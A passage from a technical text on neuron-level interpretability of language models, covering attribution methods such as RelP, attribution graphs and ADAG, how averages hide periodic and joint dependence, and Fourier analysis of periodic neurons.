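The last step comes from *ADAG* by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who computed such credits for neurons throughout the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In later layers, most of the credit went to the opening marker. They suspect this happens because attention heads tend to put their weight on the first token, and they leave the marker out of their analysis. Leaving it out is reasonable for finding relevant words, but the remaining credits no longer add up to the activation.

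They also measured how far back a neuron's input reaches. They picked 128 random neurons in each layer, took the 20 excerpts that activated each neuron most, and calculated how much of the activation could be attributed to the nearest preceding tokens. The last eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, and for less and less of it in later layers. Someone who reads only the highlighted word and the few words before it in the top examples will therefore miss much of what a late-layer neuron depends on.

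### How accurate the scores are

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who gave what to whom, similar to Nanda's. For each model, they computed the correlation between RelP's estimates and the actual effects of patching.

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
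|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The last row, Qwen2 7B, matters more for anyone studying a current model than the paper's headline result, the jump for GPT-2 Large. Qwen2 7B is the largest model tested and the closest in size to Llama 3.1 8B, and RelP reaches only 0.55 to 0.62 on it. The gains were generally smaller for attention outputs, and on GPT-2 Small plain attribution patching did slightly better than RelP (0.979 against 0.962). None of these runs froze the attention weights, so they don't test that rule.

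Arora and colleagues did freeze them, and tested the result on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts follow four templates, from "The parents" (are or is) to "The secretaries near the cars" (have or has), where the noun nearest the verb can differ in number from the subject. Each prompt is paired with one whose subject has the opposite number. The researchers used RelP to score every MLP neuron on 300 pairs, kept the k highest-scoring neurons, and set every other MLP neuron to its average activation. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb on 40 new pairs.

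Two numbers summarise the outcome. Let m(M) be the average preference for the right verb in the full model, m(C) the preference with only the chosen neurons intact, m(rest) the preference with only the other neurons intact, and m(∅) the preference with all of them averaged out:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the right verb scores 5 points above the wrong one in the full model, 1 point above in the averaged-out model, and 4.6 points above with only the chosen neurons, faithfulness is 0.9. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without it. (This completeness is unrelated to that of integrated gradients.) Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the discarded neurons lowered the right verb's lead.

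With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, both numbers were nearly perfect. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and it used ten backward passes to RelP's one. RelP still did better when Arora and colleagues withheld the partner prompts and measured every activation against zero. This setup is closer to ordinary text, which has no matched pairs.

We can interpret the neurons found this way by the inputs they respond to. In a 500-neuron circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. The important neurons at "cars" are in the last layers and track the form of the upcoming verb. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages and on plural English acronyms such as "EVs".

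But RelP's advantage disappears on a benchmark that compares whole attention heads and MLP layers. The score is the distance of faithfulness from 1, averaged over circuits of all sizes, so lower is better. Random choice gets 0.74, while RelP and a version of plain attribution patching both get 0.08, even though Arora and colleagues report the best of several RelP variants. RelP seems to help most with fine-grained units such as neurons, which are the units of interest here. But all these tests measure which units affect the model's output, so they give only indirect evidence about which words affect a neuron.

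### Following the signal from unit to unit

Attributing a neuron's activation directly to the input tokens leaves out the intermediate computation. We often want to know which earlier neurons or learned features feed into the neuron, because a feature such as "number ending in 6" is more informative than the token "36".

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph of these connections for one prompt, which they call an attribution graph. They first train a large transcoder whose learned features stand in for the model's MLPs, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the values they took on the prompt. Each feature then reads from a residual stream that is a plain sum of earlier contributions. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

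edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight of an edge is the sum of the contributions from every linear path between its two features, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The weights of all edges into the target feature t, including those from the token vectors, sum to its pre-activation. One backward pass from t, with the MLP outputs held constant, computes all these weights. Repeating this for the strongest sources traces t's input back to the words.

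The OR neuron, h₁ − h₂, shows how this differs from a gradient. At (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the neuron has edges of 2 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, which add up to its output of 1. One layer back, x₁ has an edge of 1 to both h₁ and h₂. These two routes cancel in the gradient, but the graph keeps both.

An edge of this kind measures the direct effect of one unit on another, which is the influence that doesn't pass through any neuron or feature in between. The total effect also includes influence through all the indirect routes. If a neuron adds 0.4 to a later one directly and 1.0 through a third neuron, the direct effect is 0.4 and the total effect is 1.4. In RelP, holding the MLPs in the intermediate layers constant gives direct effects, and letting the signal pass through them gives total effects.

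Direct effects are better for building a graph, because a total-effect edge also counts influence that passes through intermediate neurons, which other edges already represent. Arora and colleagues compared the two on verb agreement, starting from the top thousand neurons. Direct-effect edges did better and reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges, which is still far more than anyone can read.

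Ameisen and colleagues recover total influence from the direct edges. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each unit so that they add up to 1. With the results in a matrix A, the influence along routes of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For the OR neuron, the share from h₁ is 2/3 and from h₂ 1/3, and each of those owes half to x₁ (leaving out the bias), so the influence of x₁ is 1/2. The AND neuron gives 1/2 as well. Influence can show that an input takes part, but the absolute values throw away whether it excites or inhibits, and the figure doesn't reveal whether one input would have been enough.

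The graph is useful for correcting labels. Ameisen and colleagues report that, from dataset examples alone, they first mistook the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature for a detector of sums ending in 5. The graph distinguishes the two because the 6-plus-9 feature gets its input from features for the separate digits, while a sum feature gets its input from several features like the 6-plus-9 one.

### Testing the graph against the model

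A graph of a stand-in model may not describe the real model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence the graphs had assigned was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of two lists and is 1 when the orders agree.

Part of that agreement follows from the experiment's design. The ablations kept the attention weights frozen, as the graph does, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a fixed linear quantity that the experiment could hardly fail to confirm. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the knock-on effects as the real test. The figure also doesn't measure influence that works by changing the attention weights.

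A harder test is to apply the same disturbance to the original model and a frozen copy, then compare how it spreads. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The mismatch grew with every layer after that. The sizes of the responses diverged much more than their directions, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. A source traced one or two layers back is therefore fairly safe to believe, but a chain of ten steps to a word at the start of the prompt needs checking by experiment.

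Each graph also contains error nodes, which supply the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. These nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain the signal that comes from them. For a request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and tracing stopped there. Arora and colleagues avoid this by tracing the model's own neurons, but that leaves more units to interpret.

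It is also difficult to trace why a neuron is inactive. A graph made only of active features doesn't contain a feature that something else suppressed. By comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", Ameisen and colleagues found a case in which features for known people switch off a "can't answer" feature. Comparing matched prompts like these remains the practical way to explain why a neuron did not fire.

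### Why the model attended there

The largest gap comes from freezing attention. Credits computed with frozen attention show which information reached the neuron, but not why the model fetched that information rather than something else. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". But the model most likely found "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". The first "Aunt" affected the output by steering attention, so it gets little or no credit.

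On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the earlier letter "B" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that fire on correct options, and their experiments showed that these features play a crucial role. The graph didn't lead the researchers to these features, and they say that for many prompts this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

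An attention score has a structure that would allow tracing. It is the product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one, and each is a sum of parts:

score = q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

Each term gives the contribution of a pair of features, such as "the current word is Aunt" on the query side and "the previous word was Aunt" on the key side. The number of pairs is a problem, because about a hundred active features at each position give about 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Several heads may also contribute to the same effect, so examining any one of them would not fully explain it.

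This was only a proposal when Ameisen and colleagues described it in March 2025. Kamath and colleagues took up the problem later that year in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, as did Shu and colleagues in 2026 in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. Arora and colleagues point to Kamath and colleagues' paper as a model for credits they have not yet computed for MLP neurons, so the problem remains unsolved for neurons.

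To find the words that steer attention, a researcher can compute each word's credit with the attention patterns frozen, then replace each low-credit word in turn with another ordinary word and run the model again. If the neuron's activation changes a lot, the word probably acts through attention, and comparing the attention patterns of the two runs should show which heads changed. In "six hours after 15:00", for example, "after" may get almost no credit even though swapping it for "before" changes what the model copies to the last token.

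### Describing many neurons at once

Even without attention, a trace contains too much to read. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. The ADAG pipeline from April 2026 automates that work.

For each neuron in the circuit, it computes two lists. One is the credit of each word for the neuron's activation, and the other is the neuron's contribution to the score of each likely next word. Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. ADAG measures the similarity of each pair of lists on a scale up to 1, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

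similarity = 2 × inputs × outputs / (inputs + outputs)

Neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined similarity of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The lower score separates neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer. After clustering, language models write and score a description of each cluster as they did for single neurons, except that the scoring model predicts credits instead of activations.

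On 50 questions about state capitals, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 clusters. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing a cluster that promotes the first word of a capital made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most other clusters had little effect on their own. These results agree with the earlier manual analysis, so the clusters reflect real structure in the circuit.

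The descriptions are less dependable. For eight hand-made groups of neurons, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and an expert's scored 0.78, but the automatic ones were the best of twenty attempts, which favours them. Some are garbled. For example, the input description for a cluster about Iowa mentions "Rapids" in relation to NYC, although Cedar Rapids is in Iowa. The clusters also overlap considerably, with an average separation score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers choose how many clusters there are.

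Arora and colleagues used ADAG to trace the circuits of 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four graphics processors. But ADAG assigns each credit to a whole token, so a high credit for "36" doesn't show which property of the number matters. It then averages the credits over all the neurons in a cluster, so a neuron that fires on even numbers and one that fires on odd numbers can get the same description.

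## Why averages hide periodic and joint dependence

Averaging over a cluster can merge a neuron that fires on even numbers with one that fires on odd numbers. Averaging a single neuron over many inputs can lose just as much. Take a made-up neuron whose inputs are two digits, x and y, each from 0 to 9, and whose activation is

a(x, y) = cos(2π(x + y)/10)

The activation depends only on the last digit of the sum:

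| Last digit of x + y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The two digits determine the activation completely, yet several of the usual summaries come out at exactly zero.

### Summaries that come out at zero

With x fixed at 3, the sum runs from 3 to 12 as y goes from 0 to 9, and its last digit takes each of the ten values once. The ten activations add up to 0, because last digits five apart have opposite activations. The same happens for every x, so a plot of the mean activation against x is a flat line at 0. The activation has zero correlation with x and with y. Even its correlation with x + y is 0, because correlation measures only how well a straight line fits.

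A ReLU neuron can't output negative numbers, so a more realistic version replaces them with 0. For every x, this leaves one activation of 1, two of 0.81, two of 0.31 and five of 0, with a mean of 0.32. When y is 0, changing x from 0 to 5 lowers the activation from 1 to 0, but a researcher who saw only the flat line of means would reasonably conclude that the neuron ignores x.

To take gradients, we treat x and y as continuous quantities. The slope is the same for both inputs:

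∂a/∂x = ∂a/∂y = −(2π/10) sin(2π(x + y)/10)

It is −0.60 at (1, 1) and 0.60 at (4, 4), and it averages 0 over the hundred pairs.

Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (5, 5) gives both inputs a credit of 0. Along the path, the activation falls from 1 to −1 and rises back to 1, so the falling and rising slopes cancel. From (0, 0) to (3, 2), the activation falls from 1 to −1, and the average slope is −0.4 for each input. The credits are 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 for x and 2 × −0.4 = −0.8 for y. They add up to the correct change of −2, but x gets more credit only because 3 is further from 0 than 2. If x can exceed 9, the input (13, 2) has the same activation as (3, 2), but the credits become −1.73 and −0.27.

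Averaging these credits over all hundred pairs doesn't help either. It gives −0.5 for each input, which reflects only the choice of a baseline where the activation peaks.

The cancellation is exact only if the averaged variable covers whole cycles. If y runs from 0 to 14, five values are left over after one full cycle, and the mean over y is a wave in x with a height of 0.22. That wave would reveal the period, but the neuron's dependence on x would look about a fifth of its real size.

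### Splitting the variance into main and joint effects

Statisticians have a standard way to measure what such averages miss. The functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, splits the activation into four parts:

a(x, y) = m + f(x) + g(y) + j(x, y)

Here m is the overall mean. The main effect f(x) is the mean over y at that value of x, minus m, and g(y) is the same for y. The joint effect j(x, y) is whatever remains. If the inputs vary independently, as they do on a full grid, the variances add up:

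Var(a) = Var(f) + Var(g) + Var(j)

*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) traces the split to Hoeffding in 1948 and the indices based on it to Sobol' in 1993. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) gives the two that matter here. For the input x they are

first-order index = Var(f) / Var(a)

total index = (Var(f) + Var(j)) / Var(a)

For the cosine neuron, m, f and g are all 0, so the joint effect is the whole activation. Both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1, and they add up to 2 because each includes the joint part. We can also compute the total index of x directly from the grid. We compute the variance over x separately for each y, average these variances and divide by the variance of the whole grid. Here each of these variances is 0.5 and so is the variance of the whole grid, so the total index is 1.

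An input is irrelevant only if its total index is close to zero, according to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022). A first-order index of zero isn't enough. The table compares some units from earlier sections and a new exclusive-or neuron, with each input value equally common. The new neuron fires when exactly one input is on, and the toy network computes it as h₁ − 2h₂.

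| Unit | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input | Share of variance that is joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two on/off inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AND neuron | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| OR neuron | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Exclusive-or neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires when a + b is at least 100 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fires when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
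| Fires when a + b ends in 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging activity over b for each value of a clearly reveals arithmetic neurons that respond to the size of a + b, because larger values of a make them fire more often. It misses neurons that respond to the last digit of the sum, since they fire equally often for every value of a.

Averages can also hide dependence that isn't periodic, as in the exclusive-or neuron. Switching x₁ on raises its activation by 1 when x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is on, so the average effect is zero. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) assigns 0 to both inputs, as it did for the cosine neuron at (5, 5).

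A gated neuron can easily depend on an input that has no main effect. Suppose the gate depends only on the number x and the up value only on the number y, so that the activation is G(x) × U(y). The mean over y is then G(x) times the mean of U. If the up values average zero, this mean is zero for every x, however strongly the gate depends on x.

The indices are the same for the AND neuron and the OR neuron, because squaring removes the sign of the joint effect. At (1, 1) the joint effect is 0.25 for the AND neuron and −0.25 for the OR neuron, so looking at j itself as well as its variance is useful. The indices also don't describe the form of the dependence. A grid of random numbers whose rows and columns all average zero would have the same indices as the cosine neuron. Finding the form requires other tools, such as Fourier transforms, gradient covariance and spike-triggered methods.

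With d inputs, there are 2ᵈ − 1 indices, more than a million for a 20-word prompt, so practitioners rarely go beyond pairs and rely on the total index for the rest. The variances add up only when the inputs are independent. In ordinary text, digits tend to follow dollar signs, so the split of variance between them is unreliable unless the researcher builds prompts that vary the two separately.

### What an average gradient can prove

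The mean gradient and the mean squared gradient give different kinds of evidence about the total index. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, survey the bounds. Let w be the mean gradient with respect to x, v the mean squared gradient, and D the variance of the output. If x has a normal distribution with variance σ², then

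σ²w²/D ≤ total index of x ≤ σ²v/D

If the mean gradient is far from zero, x therefore matters, but x may also matter when the mean gradient is zero. If the mean squared gradient is small relative to D, x hardly matters.

A large mean squared gradient is weaker evidence. For the cosine neuron it is about 0.20, half of (2π/10)². If x is spread evenly over a range of length L, the upper bound is L²v/(π²D), which for a range of 10 comes to 4, although no total index can exceed 1. The bound grows with the square of the number of cycles in the range, so a neuron that wiggles quickly gets a large value even if the wiggles are small. (Dividing by D accounts for their size only when they make up all of the neuron's variation.)

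Gradients take less computation than total indices. Estimating the total indices of 20 inputs from 1,000 sampled points takes 21,000 runs of the function, while backpropagation computes the gradients at those points with at most about as much computation as 6,000 runs.

For number tokens, a better measure is the mean squared change when one number replaces its neighbour. For the cosine neuron this is 0.19, nearly the same as the mean squared gradient.

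### Individual curves

The flat line for the cosine neuron is an example of a partial dependence plot, which Friedman (2001) introduced in *Greedy function approximation* as a way to inspect any fitted model. To draw one for x, we set x to a chosen value in every case of a dataset, leave each case's other inputs alone, and average the model's outputs:

PD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ a(x, other inputs of case i)

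Friedman himself warned that such a plot is a useful summary only when the effect of x doesn't depend too strongly on the other inputs. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, gave an example of how badly it can fail. They simulated 1,000 cases of

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each X lies between −1 and 1. Y falls by 5 per unit of X₂ in about half of the cases and rises by 5 in the others. They fitted a standard machine-learning model to this data, and its partial dependence plot for X₂ was nearly flat.

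Their remedy is to draw one curve per case instead of averaging. Some of these individual conditional expectation curves rise and others fall, which makes it clear that X₂ matters. The partial dependence plot is the mean of these curves, so drawing them requires no extra runs of the model.

The cosine neuron has ten such curves for x, one for each value of y. Each is a full wave from −1 to 1, shifted one step from the next, and at any x their heights average 0. If x and y had no joint effect on the neuron, the curves would differ only by a vertical shift. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve and the standard deviation of the slopes at each x, which shows where the joint effect is. For the cosine neuron, that standard deviation is 0.44 at every x.

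Colouring the individual curves by a second variable can reveal which input is responsible for their differences. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of an area's homes was largely flat. Colouring the individual curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

For a neuron in a language model, each curve comes from a different prompt in which the same number is varied. *VINE* (2019) points out that plots with many curves become unreadable because the lines cover one another. With two variables, the activation grid avoids this because each row is one curve. With more variables, it helps to plot ten or twenty randomly chosen curves on top of the mean.

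### The average that keeps the wave

Averaging does not hide the wave if we group the hundred pairs by the last digit of their sum. Each group then contains ten pairs with identical activations, so plotting the group means reproduces the whole wave. In a real network, where other influences add noise, averaging within these groups would make the wave clearer.

But this requires knowing in advance that the sum is the right variable. Grouping by the last digit of the difference x − y (adding 10 when the difference is negative) seems just as sensible, yet the activations in each of the ten groups average 0. For example, the pairs with x = y have sums ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each twice, and their activations cancel out.

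You can check a grouping by dividing the variance of the group means by the variance of all the activations. This ratio is the first-order index of the grouping variable. It is 1 for the last digit of the sum and 0 for each of x, y and the last digit of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues took this kind of average when they plotted a feature's mean activation against position in the line. The spread of activations at each position shows whether something else, such as the line width, also matters.

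### Effects that flip between prompts

Effects can also cancel when researchers rank the parts of a model by their average effect over a set of prompts. Suppose one neuron raises the score of the right answer by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, so it ranks below a neuron that raises the score by 0.1 on every prompt.

The evidence that effects vary this much comes from work on circuits, which scores connections between components by their effect on the output. This work gives little direct evidence about what a neuron responds to, but it averages effects in the same way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of connections in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With gradient estimates,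 it was often larger than the mean, so part of the variation comes from the estimates themselves.

In some cases the direction changes too. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and the circuits of one group shared almost nothing with those of the other. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. The circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave the wrong form 0.22 more probability on the same prompt.

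An average can also merge two mechanisms without cancelling either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two kinds of prompt and averaged the scores of connections in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts were addition problems, and the others listed which object is in which box and left the model to name the object in one of them.

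| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks, yet only 28% of its connections appear in both of the separate circuits. Its high score does not reveal that it contains two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose first clustering the prompts by their patterns of scores, then averaging only within clusters. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found that circuits traced for single prompts form clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend on the order in which a sentence mentions two people, and in Pythia, another small model, they depend on finer details of wording.

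Circuits with different structures can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using groups of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked about as well on the other word groups as on its own. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Before concluding that two prompt groups use separate mechanisms, a researcher should test each group's circuit on the other group, as Wu and colleagues and Rai and colleagues did.

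Two recent methods replace the plain mean. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 small on six tasks. A score based on the average direction of the gradients did no better than random on most of them. A decomposition of the same gradients that keeps their variation across prompts matched standard attribution methods, so the mean had discarded most of the useful information.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact fixed, rephrases the prompt m times and combines a learned feature's scores Φ₁ to Φₘ with a power mean:

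combined score = ((1/m) Σ Φₚ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Circuit-Diff* reports ρ = ½ as "breadth" and ρ = 2 as "peak". A feature that scores 1 on all four phrasings has the same mean as one that scores 4 on a single phrasing and 0 on the others, but the first has a breadth and peak of 1, while the second has a breadth of 0.25 and a peak of 2. *Circuit-Diff* also discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. This is sensible when only the wording changes, but on prompts with different numbers it would discard the cosine neuron.

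### Adding up token positions

Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. A common procedure, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses for prompts without a shared template, sums a unit's effects over all token positions and then averages over prompts. A unit with an effect of 3 at one token and −3 at another gets a score of 0.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much cancellation across positions changes the ranking of a model's connections. Using GPT-2 small and sentences about who gave what to whom, they ranked the connections twice, once by summing absolute scores over positions and once by summing signed scores, which can cancel. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. Rankings made the same way from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%, so chance explains little of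 the difference.

Taking absolute values before summing prevents cancellation, but the sum can still favor many small effects over one large one. A connection with an effect of 10 at each of 20 positions scores 200 and outranks one with an effect of 100 at the single position that matters. Ranking by the largest absolute score at any position instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for the control.

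Haklay and colleagues therefore keep positions separate. When prompts differ in length, they label stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. On a task about dates, the circuits they found this way were about as faithful as before, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. A researcher can use the same labelling to average a neuron's credits separately for "first number", "operator" and "second number".

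### What to report beside each average

Each of these averages needs a companion that can't cancel:

| Average | Value for the cosine neuron | What to report beside it | Value for the cosine neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation at each x | 0 | Standard deviation over y at each x, and some individual curves | 0.71 |
| First-order index of x | 0 | Total index of x | 1 |
| Mean gradient | 0 | Mean squared gradient | 0.20 |
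| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (5, 5) | 0 and 0 | Lowest and highest activation along the path | −1 and 1 |

Scores averaged over prompts can be reported alongside the mean absolute score, the share of prompts with scores of each sign, and a separate mean for each template. Scores summed over positions can be reported alongside the largest absolute score and its position. Méloux and colleagues also recommend redrawing the set of prompts at random at least 100 times and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap.

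The signed average is still worth reporting because it shows the direction of an effect and lets random errors cancel. Errors don't cancel when scores are squared or converted to absolute values before averaging. For example, if an input has no effect but its estimated score is randomly 0.5 or −0.5, the mean approaches 0 as the number of prompts grows, while the mean absolute score stays at 0.5. A large mean absolute score should therefore be compared with a control, such as the same calculation for an input known to be irrelevant.

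## Detecting periods and joint dependence

The cosine neuron and a grid of random numbers can have the same total index. A Fourier transform can distinguish them by rewriting each grid as a sum of waves, which takes only a few waves for a neuron that follows a period but thousands for the random grid.

### The Fourier transform of a grid

Suppose the grid covers N values of x and N values of y, both starting at 0 and rising in steps of 1. The procedure is:

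1. Record the activation a(x, y) for all N² pairs and subtract the mean.
2. Compute the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, which takes one function call in most numerical libraries:

   F(j, k) = (1/N²) Σₓ Σᵧ a(x, y) e^(−2πi(jx + ky)/N)

3. Square the size of each F(j, k). This is the energy of the wave that completes j cycles along x and k cycles along y.
4. Divide each energy by the variance of the grid. The results are shares that add up to 1.
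5. Add up the shares on each axis and each diagonal, and convert the position of every large peak into a period, N/j.

A wave with k = 0 doesn't change with y, so the energy on the k = 0 axis measures the main effect of x, and its share is the first-order index of x. The j = 0 axis does the same for y. Energy off both axes measures the joint effect. Waves with j = k depend only on x + y, and waves with j = −k only on x − y. Software usually lists −k as N − k. Because activations are real numbers, every peak at (j, k) has an equal peak at (−j, −k).

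On a 100 × 100 grid, the cosine neuron has just two peaks, at (10, 10) and (90, 90), so all of its energy is on the sum diagonal. A neuron that multiplies a wave in x by a wave in y has four:

cos(2πx/10) × cos(2πy/10) = ½ cos(2π(x + y)/10) + ½ cos(2π(x − y)/10)

A gated neuron whose gate follows one number and whose up value follows the other can easily produce four peaks, two on the sum diagonal and two on the difference diagonal. Energy on the sum diagonal is therefore weak evidence that a neuron tracks the sum unless the difference diagonal is nearly empty.

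The transform needs a value in every cell. If the grid has blanks, such as subtraction problems with the negative answers left out, you can fit sines and cosines to the remaining cells by least squares. These waves are no longer orthogonal, so the share attributed to each one depends on which others you include in the fit.

### How much one frequency explains

A neuron that follows a single period in both inputs has its energy in eight waves, the ones in which j and k are each 0, f or −f, leaving out (0, 0). Their combined share is

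share(f) = Σ |F(j, k)|² / Var(a)

and it equals the fraction of variance that a least-squares fit with those waves would explain. On a 100 × 100 grid of random noise, eight waves out of 9,999 would explain about 0.08%. A share of 85% is clearly not chance, but it need not mean that the neuron is periodic. A low share can also come from a perfectly periodic neuron.

| Unit, with a and b from 0 to 99 | Where the energy lies | Share at the strongest period |
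|---|---|---|
| Cosine of a + b with period 10 | Sum diagonal | 100% |
| Fires when a + b ends in 5 | Sum diagonal, at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 | 22% |
| Fires when a ends in 8 | The a axis, at the same five periods | 22% |
| Fires when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | Axes, diagonals and the space between, at combinations of the same periods | 8% |
| Fires when a is at least 50 | The a axis, mostly at period 100 | 81% |
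| Rises steadily with a | The a axis, mostly at period 100 | 61% |

The low shares come from sharp bumps. A unit that fires on one digit in ten is a row of narrow spikes, and smooth waves can add up to a narrow spike only with the help of harmonics, which are waves that complete two, three or more cycles in each period. The remedy is to add up the energy of all the harmonics. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, do this for the vectors that language models assign to number tokens:

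Φ_T = Σ |F at frequency ℓ/T|², for ℓ from 1 to T − 1

Φ_T equals, up to a constant, the variance of the group means when we group numbers by their remainder after division by T. For T = 10, adding the harmonics is therefore the same as grouping numbers by last digit and checking how much the group means vary. The total for period 10 includes the waves with periods 5 and 2, so a neuron that fires on even numbers gets a full score for period 10 as well as period 2. It helps to compute the totals for all three periods.

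### Errors that come from the numbers tested

The 81% for "a is at least 50" comes from a range that covers only one cycle. The transform treats the grid as repeating, with 0 following 99, so a neuron that switches on halfway looks like a square wave with period 100. Testing the neuron on 100 to 199 would distinguish the two, because a periodic neuron would switch off again at 100 while a threshold neuron would stay on. A claimed period is much more reliable when the range covers several full cycles.

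A short range also blurs the period. A transform over N numbers tests only the periods N, N/2, N/3 and so on:

| Numbers tested | Periods available near 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 20, 10, 6.7 |
| 0 to 99 | 11.1, 10, 9.1 |
| 0 to 999 | 10.1, 10, 9.9 |

If the true period lies between two of these, its energy spreads over the neighbouring periods. A wave with period 7 completes 14.3 cycles between 0 and 99, so about three quarters of its energy appears at a period of 7.14 and about an eighth at 6.67. Cutting the range to 98 numbers puts all the energy at a period of 7.

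Skipping numbers can make a short period look like a long one, an error called aliasing. Suppose a neuron has period 10 and the researcher tests 0, 9, 18, 27 and so on. The last digits run 0, 9, 8, 7, and the activation repeats only after ten steps, at 90, so the plot shows a smooth wave with an apparent period of 90. A step of no more than half the shortest period that might matter avoids this. If testing every number is impractical, a random selection is better than a regular one, because no single false period fits irregular gaps.

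### The founding case: addition that wraps around

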